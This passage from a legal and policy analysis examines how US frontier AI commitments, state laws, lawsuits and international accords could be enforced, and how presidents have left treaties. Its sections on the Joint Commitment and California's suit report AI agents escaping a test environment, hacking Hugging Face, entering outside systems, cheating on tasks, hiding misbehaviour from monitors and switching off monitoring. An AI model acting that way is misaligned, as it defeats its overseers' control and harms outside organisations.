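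Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for classified testing and voluntary early access but created no new power over developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers that join the voluntary framework can help choose the trusted partners that receive such a model early. Section 3(c) rules out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licences or approval before release.

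The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later, under different legal authority. On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only", particularly since the administration did not publish the framework it completed in August.

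This is a largely fair description of that summer, since OpenAI had just watched the government shut off a competitor's models. But a licensing law would let the government refuse permission to release a model and penalize a developer who released it anyway, and the June order does neither. If a developer ignored a request under the order, officials would have to rely on another law, which might not apply. The reasoning in the steel case suggests that officials may warn a company of action they already have the power to take, but it does not give them that power.

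### A worked example: a cap on training runs

Suppose a President signs an executive agreement with China under which each government "shall ensure" that no developer in its territory uses more than 10^27 operations (arithmetic steps such as multiplications) in a single training run. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that cap in about 116 days. Suppose also that an American developer announces that it will exceed the cap.

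The United States would be responsible to China if it let the run continue. Under international law, a government cannot excuse a breach on the ground that its own law gave it no power to act. But the developer would not have broken American law. A judge would probably refuse to enforce the cap directly, because the agreement settles no claims, is addressed to governments, and is not implemented by any statute. The President would have to rely on existing powers to enforce it.

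| Power | What Washington could do | Why the run might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep foreign staff away from the weights; require licences for foreign users | Americans could finish the run in the United States |
| Defense Production Act | Demand reports on the run; try to divert computing capacity to defence | A report does not stop a run, and diversion for this purpose is untested |
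| Emergency economic powers | Block foreign investors or partners | A domestic project might have none |
| Procurement | Refuse or cancel federal contracts | The developer could give up the business |
| June 2026 executive order | Ask for access before release | Access is voluntary and comes after training |

Export controls would be the strongest way to apply an accord to a private developer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists meeting the country's declared international obligations among its purposes, so the accord would help to justify refusing an export licence. A developer that expected to sell its model worldwide would then risk losing its foreign customers, and many companies would probably give in. A developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research would have less to lose, and it could finish the training run while the legal dispute continued.

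The President could also ask each developer to promise to stay below the cap, as the State Department asked the steel producers. That would be lawful and quick, and might be enough if only a few developers were involved and all of them wanted the limit. But whether the United States kept its binding promise to China would then depend on companies that were free to change their minds.

New legislation could close this gap. In early December 2026 Congress had three main frontier AI bills before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how well they would support a limit on training.

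The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, comes closest to letting the government apply an accord to private developers. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is clearly one of those inputs, so the center could use this provision to apply an accord's cap on it. A court might still have to decide whether the center could set the limit itself or only enforce one the developer had proposed. Congress could avoid that dispute by amending the bill to require that limits follow any international agreement in force.

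Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer could therefore exceed the cap on training operations without breaking any rule until it tried to release the model. Even then, officials might have to show that the model was dangerous, not just that its training had exceeded the cap. If the cap was meant to prevent accidents inside the laboratory, approval at release would come too late.

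The revised FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least suited to applying an accord to a private developer. It contains no binding federal safety standards. The original version of July 2026 concentrated on independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such audits could help show whether a developer had exceeded the accord's limit. The power to block a dangerous model would help only if officials could show that the model was dangerous as well as large.

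Other bills would restrict AI development more crudely. One from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on matters including government review of AI products, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). This would slow the growth of computing power, but a developer could still exceed the cap in a data centre it already had. In September Sanders was also seeking a ban on superintelligence, and Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch". Neither proposal had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

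Timing is a problem even for the SAFE AI Act. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. If the agreement with China took effect on signature, the United States could be bound for a year and a half by a cap it had no reliable power to enforce. The negotiators could avoid this by having the cap start only after each government had notified the other that its domestic law was in place.

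## Whether developers keep voluntary commitments

A President who asked developers to stay below a cap on training runs would be relying on their word. Developers have made formal safety promises to governments since 2023, so there is some evidence of how well they keep them. The leading companies have kept many of the promises that outsiders can check. But many promises are too vague to check, and most companies have disclosed little about some important ones, such as protecting their models from theft.

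### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

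The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording for each. A company earned one point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest.

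The companies in the study scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with four. The study covered five of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026, and their scores average 71 per cent. The sixth, Elon Musk's xAI, did not sign the 2023 commitments.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their summary but 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure fits the scores they describe. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two can have met only one each, for a total of eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent.

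A company could score zero in this study without having broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have guarded its model weights well and said nothing about it. Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for low security scores, since details of the defences could help a thief, but a poor one for the next-lowest score, 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Half the companies scored zero on that commitment, although a reward scheme must be publicised to attract reports.

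Some scores were probably too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produced either and got the points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum where they could share information about risks, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had agreed to share non-public information with the government.

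The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. Every company published its models' capabilities, for example, but each had a commercial reason to do so anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. They blame part of the problem on the White House, which used vague wording and did not set up a way to monitor the results. They recommend that companies report what they have done within a fixed period, such as six months.

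### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Several were based outside the United States, including Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of severe risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy any model that it could not keep below that level.

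That last promise was stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company could choose its own limit and revise it later. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The Seoul commitments required companies to publish a safety framework by a deadline, so outsiders could easily check whether they had. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a March 2025 paper from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, were not on the list.

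xAI met the deadline only with a draft. The company said the draft would apply to future models and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date too, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out, and published the final framework in August 2025. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since so many companies published just before it. It had less effect on those that missed it, because the only penalty was bad publicity.

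It is harder to judge whether companies followed their published frameworks. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published safety information about it only weeks later. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results after a release and did not specify who would decide such a dispute.

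### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, are not on the list.

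The meeting followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

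The Joint Commitment is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It has four steps, which the signatories call "layers of controls and audits". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and paraphrases most of the text. The companies gave no dates in September, but agreed on some dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

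| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and ensure they do not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
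| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They said that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," but that each company was committed to them whether or not the law required it.

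The Joint Commitment contains no penalty. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies would be "policing each other", because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong.

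Developers have some reason to report each other's failures, since a serious accident at one could bring regulation or lawsuits on all of them. But a company that reports a rival's failure would draw attention to risks in its own products, and it seldom knows what happens inside the rival's laboratory. Nvidia would also be criticising its own customers, because it sells chips to other developers.

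The four layers also require each company to look for problems and fix them, but they leave out the strongest part of the Seoul commitments, a level of risk at which the company must stop training or hold back a model. An auditor could confirm that every control worked as intended even if the controls were weak. Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, with no stated duty to publish them. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the 2023 commitments.

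### What happened after the signing

Trump said on 29 September that he would name someone within days to oversee the accord. He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, and he compared the agreement to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The overseer was the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Clayton's three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, attended the December meeting with the companies. The White House published the resulting dates in a statement on X.

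The dates make the accord easier to check. By the new year, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the dates do not settle how independent the auditor must be, what access it will have, or what happens if it finds a serious fault. The most important date is also the least firm. Each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

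None of the deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so it was too soon to say whether the companies were complying. Even full compliance would be hard to interpret because, as the Associated Press pointed out, the companies already took some of these steps or had promised to. The 2023 commitments, for example, had included internal and external testing of models. A company could therefore keep the Joint Commitment by renaming a team it already had.

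The Joint Commitment is not an international agreement, because the United States was the only government that took part. The Senate therefore had nothing to consent to, and other countries have no right to complain if a company breaks its commitments. In legal terms, it most resembles the foreign steel producers' letters to the State Department, which the President could not enforce. It would also be hard to enforce as a contract, because the government does not appear to have promised anything in return.

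### Laws that require companies to keep their promises

A legislature can make a voluntary commitment enforceable by requiring companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. California did this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must write a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. They may not make misleading statements about whether they comply with it, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

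SB 53 requires a practice that the leading developers had promised in Seoul. A company still decides what its framework contains and may change it, as long as it publishes the change and gives its reasons. But it now breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework it has published.

The first public dispute arose within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required models with that rating to have special safeguards against deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated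 California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but was confident it had complied.

OpenAI's reading of the framework is convenient for OpenAI, and the company explained it only in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for long periods, so it relied on indirect tests. Still, the dispute was about what the framework required, and a court could decide that by reading it. Under the Seoul commitments alone, there would have been no forum to settle the same dispute. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

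Other laws add duties that no company has to volunteer for:

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
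| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models; report serious incidents; protect the models from theft | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

New York's law will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The Illinois law will require roughly what the Joint Commitment's third layer asks companies to do voluntarily.

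The EU has combined binding duties with a voluntary code. The AI Act sets general duties for developers whose models could pose "systemic" risks, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how a developer can meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

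The European code and the G7's code of conduct are both voluntary and cover similar subjects. A developer that ignores the G7 code risks criticism, but one that ignores the European code must still satisfy a regulator and has given up the easiest way to do so.

### Safety promises and consumer protection law

A company can also face legal action over a voluntary promise if the promise misleads the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under a law that does not mention AI. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive them.

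The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company then violates it. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the company accepted an order that became final the next year. Facebook had made those promises voluntarily, but the order made breaking them punishable, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

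Safety promises are harder to police this way because a statement like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to be clearly false. A specific claim, such as "we have hired an external auditor", can be proved false. The December dates have increased the six companies' legal risk, perhaps unintentionally, because each will soon have to say something specific. A company that openly abandons its promise would be at less legal risk than one that quietly ignores it, since it would not be misleading anyone about its current conduct.

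Enforcement also depends on the agency's willingness to act. Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. In October, however, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

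### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary" (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

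*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main arguments in the state's lawsuit. The first is that OpenAI's conduct is a "public nuisance", an old legal category for activities that interfere with the public's rights, such as polluting a river. The second is that the company's safety and security promises were deceptive, because its models ignored instructions, cheated on tasks, hid their misbehaviour from monitors and attacked other companies' systems. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

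OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It said that since the hack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

The nuisance argument does not depend on any promise, so it would allow a court to order changes at a developer without an accord or a new AI law. But it is also uncertain, because OpenAI could argue that the hack harmed one company and not the public at large. California's courts have interpreted the doctrine broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. Bonta will presumably try to show that OpenAI also knew of a danger and carried on.

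The deception argument is the main test of whether a developer can be held to its promises. If it succeeds, a safety promise made to reassure the public could cost a company money even though no law required the promise. If it fails because OpenAI's statements were too general, developers will have good reason to make only general promises.

The suit may also make developers less willing to disclose problems, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence. These include its report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and research in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The scores for the 2023 commitments suggest that many companies already disclose little when they have a choice. Laws like SB 53 partly solve this problem by making some disclosures compulsory.

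The Hugging Face hack happened in July, two months before OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment, so it cannot have breached that accord. A similar incident after 31 January 2027 could breach it, because by then each company is supposed to have minimum standards for preventing its models from entering other systems. A state could then compare the company's statements with its actions.

OpenAI faces other legal pressure that does not depend on the Joint Commitment being binding. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in 2026, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, Action News Jax reported. A coalition of 15 states has demanded explanations for the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a class action over the same breach, the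 plaintiffs argue under California's computer crime law that OpenAI is responsible even though its agent acted on its own.

### Whether promises lead to laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the promises are useful because they set standards that legislators later adopt. At the September meeting, Zuckerberg called the Joint Commitment "a start", and the signatories raised the possibility of turning it into law.

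California's SB 53 is good evidence for this argument. Leading developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, most of the Seoul signatories then did the same, and California later required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. By then, companies could hardly claim that the requirement was impossible to meet. The EU's code of practice also asks developers for a safety framework, so companies that had written one for Seoul already had a draft.

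Voluntary standards can influence courts too. In a negligence case, a judge or jury may compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. If six leading developers all hire external auditors, a competitor that refuses will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. A company that followed a weak industry standard can also cite that standard in its defence.

But a law based on what companies already accept may require little of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 set a low standard: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law made the Seoul practice mandatory without fixing its main weakness, which is that each company decides how much risk is too much.

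Voluntary promises can also give politicians a reason to delay regulation. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them. More than three years later, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety, and the President was announcing another set of voluntary commitments. Duball calls the Joint Commitment a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The commitments allowed two administrations to announce progress without a vote, though they probably did not cause the delay, since Congress had many other disagreements about AI.

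Companies' promises have helped most where a legislature was willing to act on them, as in California and the EU. But lawmakers have sometimes acted first. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, two months before the six companies promised to hire auditors.

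## How long accords last with and without Senate consent

The Illinois audit law will stay in force until the state's legislature repeals it. An accord between governments is easier to end. A government can withdraw formally, usually by giving notice under the accord's exit clause, or break the terms openly, as both Vietnamese sides did after the ceasefire of 1973. It can also remain a member and quietly stop doing what it promised.

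Neglect of an accord is easy to miss when the country remains a party to it. In 2025 the United States was still a party to the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty that underlies later climate agreements. But it skipped key meetings and did not submit its required report on greenhouse gas emissions, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*. President Trump did not announce the withdrawal until January 2026.

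American presidents have repeatedly left Senate-approved treaties without asking the Senate. This weakens the legal basis for a common argument for Senate consent, that it makes an accord harder to abandon.

### Who can take the United States out of an agreement

In the nineteenth century, Presidents usually ended treaties by giving notice after Congress had authorised or instructed them to do so. In 1899 William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own authority, and over the next century this became the normal method, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

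The Supreme Court had its one chance to rule on the practice in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the case that members of Congress brought over the defence treaty with Taiwan. Carter was ending the treaty as part of recognising the People's Republic of China. A district judge held that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, and the appeals court then ruled for Carter. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument, and no single explanation won a majority:

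| Justices | Position |
|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | The elected branches must settle the dispute, not the courts |
| Powell | The case came too early, because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter |
| Marshall | Agreed to dismiss the case without giving a reason |
| Brennan | Carter had the power, because the decision followed from his recognition of Beijing |
| Blackmun, White | The Court should hear full argument first |

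Only one of the nine justices said that Carter could end the treaty, and his reason would not apply to most treaties. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, emphasizes this in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018). He proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement requires the same degree of approval from Congress as joining it did. Congress never approved the Iran nuclear deal, but Koh would still give it a role in leaving the deal, because the President was using powers over foreign commerce that Congress had delegated.

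Koh is right that the decision settled very little, but presidents have kept withdrawing from treaties, and no court has adopted his principle. The mainstream view, set out in the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of the law, is that a President may withdraw alone if international law permits it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute restricts withdrawal. Congress can therefore try to restrict withdrawal in advance, but it has seldom done so.

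In 2019, in one of its first attempts to limit withdrawal from treaties, Congress required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration ignored the requirement and left in November 2020. In *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the Department of Justice argued that the warning period interfered with the President's "exclusive authority to execute treaties". Earlier administrations had claimed that a President could leave a treaty without Congress, but this appears to be the first public claim that Congress could not stop him.

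In 2023 Congress passed a law on NATO, the first to forbid a President to withdraw from a treaty without approval from the Senate or Congress. Withdrawal now requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and the government may not spend money on it otherwise. A court would be more likely to hear a case under this law than it was in 1979, because Justice Powell's objection would no longer apply. In 2012 the Supreme Court also agreed to decide a similar conflict between a President and a statute, over how passports should record births in Jerusalem.

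Finding someone who can sue is harder. A plaintiff has to show a personal injury, and judges often find that individual members of Congress have none. An early Senate version of the NATO law included a procedure for authorising a lawsuit on behalf of either chamber, but the final text omitted it. The Brookings Institution's *Envisioning the legal fight over NATO withdrawal* describes a July 2026 meeting at which lawyers were still working out how such a case might go.

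Even Koh accepts that a President can end a genuine sole executive agreement without Congress. It is more disputed whether a President can do the same with a congressional-executive agreement. Related statutes stay in force after a withdrawal from either kind of agreement or from a treaty. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of NATO, which is mentioned in American laws on procurement, export controls and visas, although some of those laws might have little effect after a withdrawal.

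### Three Senate treaties that presidents ended alone

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. The Senate consented by 88 votes to 2. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, because he wanted to build defences that it prohibited. Representative Dennis Kucinich and other House members sued over the withdrawal, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002, ruling that the question was one for the elected branches. The treaty ended in June of that year, after almost thirty years.

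The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles launched from land. The Senate approved it 93 to 5. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the United States left in August. If the accusation was correct, the treaty had stopped working as intended well before the formal withdrawal, because Russia had been breaking it for years while remaining a party.

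The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992 by a voice vote without opposition. On 7 January 2026 Trump directed the government to leave it, along with dozens of other agreements and organisations. His memorandum left unclear whether he meant legal withdrawal, because it described withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, which a government can do without legally leaving. But the United Nations received formal notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The United States will then be the only country to have left the convention.

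None of these presidents asked Congress for a vote, and the size of the original majority gave the treaties no legal protection. A large majority may still have made leaving politically harder. The first Trump administration stayed in the climate convention even as it left the Paris climate agreement.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and allow inspections to check the limits, in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. The Obama administration treated the deal as non-binding.

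In March 2015, before negotiators had finished the Iran nuclear deal, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next President could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Congress passed a law giving itself time to review the deal, and in September 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting it. The other 42 were enough to block the resolution, but far short of the two-thirds majority needed to approve a treaty.

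Both sides began carrying out the main terms in January 2016. Congress had imposed many of the American sanctions by statute and allowed the President to waive them for limited periods, so the deal could survive only if Presidents kept renewing the waivers. Trump renewed them at first, while criticising the deal and demanding changes. On 8 May 2018, four days before the next deadline, he announced that the United States was leaving and ordered the sanctions restored.

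Trump needed no new law to leave the Iran nuclear deal and reimpose sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* concluded that past practice supported his power to withdraw on his own if the deal was non-binding, and that the sanctions statutes let him reimpose the sanctions they had allowed him to waive. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Trump's main complaints were that the limits expired too soon and did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region.

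It is less clear whether the withdrawal broke international law. Obama and Trump agreed that the deal itself was not binding, but the UN Security Council's endorsement may have made some of its terms legally binding, as The Iran Primer's *Legality of Withdrawing from Nuclear Deal* explains. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a separate agreement, a 1955 treaty of friendship that the Senate had approved. On 3 October 2018 the court ordered the United States to exempt some humanitarian goods and aircraft parts from the sanctions. The same day, the Trump administration announced that it was ending that treaty too.

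Iran kept to the deal's main limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, hoping that the European governments could make up for the lost trade. It then exceeded them in stages from July 2019, announcing many of its steps in advance, and the remaining parties could not save the deal.

The deal was weak because most of Congress opposed it from the start, and the presidential candidate who promised to abandon it then won the election. Asking for the Senate's consent would not have saved it, because the Senate would have rejected it. The non-binding form did make the exit faster. Trump could still have left a binding agreement, but a one-year notice period would have given the other governments time to negotiate or prepare.

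### The Paris climate agreement

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 shows how much a notice period can prolong an accord. President Obama joined it by executive action in September 2016, without a vote in Congress, and it took effect for the United States on 4 November. Lawyers disagree about what kind of agreement it was. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, call it a sole executive agreement, while Koh argues that Congress had implicitly authorised it through earlier support for climate diplomacy. Under either view, the next President treated it as an agreement he could end himself.

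Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, but Article 28 requires a country to wait three years after the agreement takes effect for it before giving notice, and then another year before it is out. The United States therefore remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump stood for re-election. Joe Biden won and rejoined on his first day in office, 20 January 2021. Trump gave notice again on 27 January 2025. The three-year wait had already passed, so this exit took only a year, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025), the official notice of the withdrawal.

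The exit clause kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for more than three years after President Trump decided to leave, which no American court or senator could have done. But it did not hold him to the agreement's purpose, and in June 2017 he said he would immediately stop carrying out the non-binding parts, which included the American emissions target. The policy stopped, but the delay preserved the country's legal membership and made it easier for a successor to continue.

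The ease of leaving also made it easy to return. A future President would now have to rejoin the UN climate convention first, because only its members can belong to the Paris climate agreement. Just Security argues that the Senate's 1992 consent to the convention remains in effect unless the Senate repeals it, so a President could rejoin without another vote. Nevitt and Patel also find this argument persuasive. Nobody has tested it in court, but judges who refuse to review withdrawals would probably refuse to review a return. Membership would take effect 90 days after the country rejoined the convention and 30 days after it rejoined the Paris agreement.

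| Accord | Senate support | In effect for the United States | Time in effect | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 88–2 | 1972–2002 | Almost 30 years | Six months |
| INF Treaty | 93–5 | 1988–2019 | 31 years | Six months |
| UN climate convention | Voice vote, no opposition | 1994 to February 2027 | Almost 33 years | One year |
| Paris climate agreement, first period | No vote | 2016–2020 | Four years | One year, after a three-year wait |
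| Paris climate agreement, second period | No vote | 2021–2026 | Almost five years | One year |
| Iran nuclear deal | No consent; 58 senators moved to reject it | 2016–2018 | Under two and a half years | None |

The three Senate treaties lasted far longer, but the sample is small and includes only agreements whose endings are famous. The treaties date from a time when Democrats and Republicans agreed more often on foreign policy. They also had wide support when the Senate voted, which may explain both why the Senate approved them and why they lasted. Isolating the effect of Senate consent requires many more agreements, including ones that have not ended.

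### Nyarko's study of 7,966 agreements

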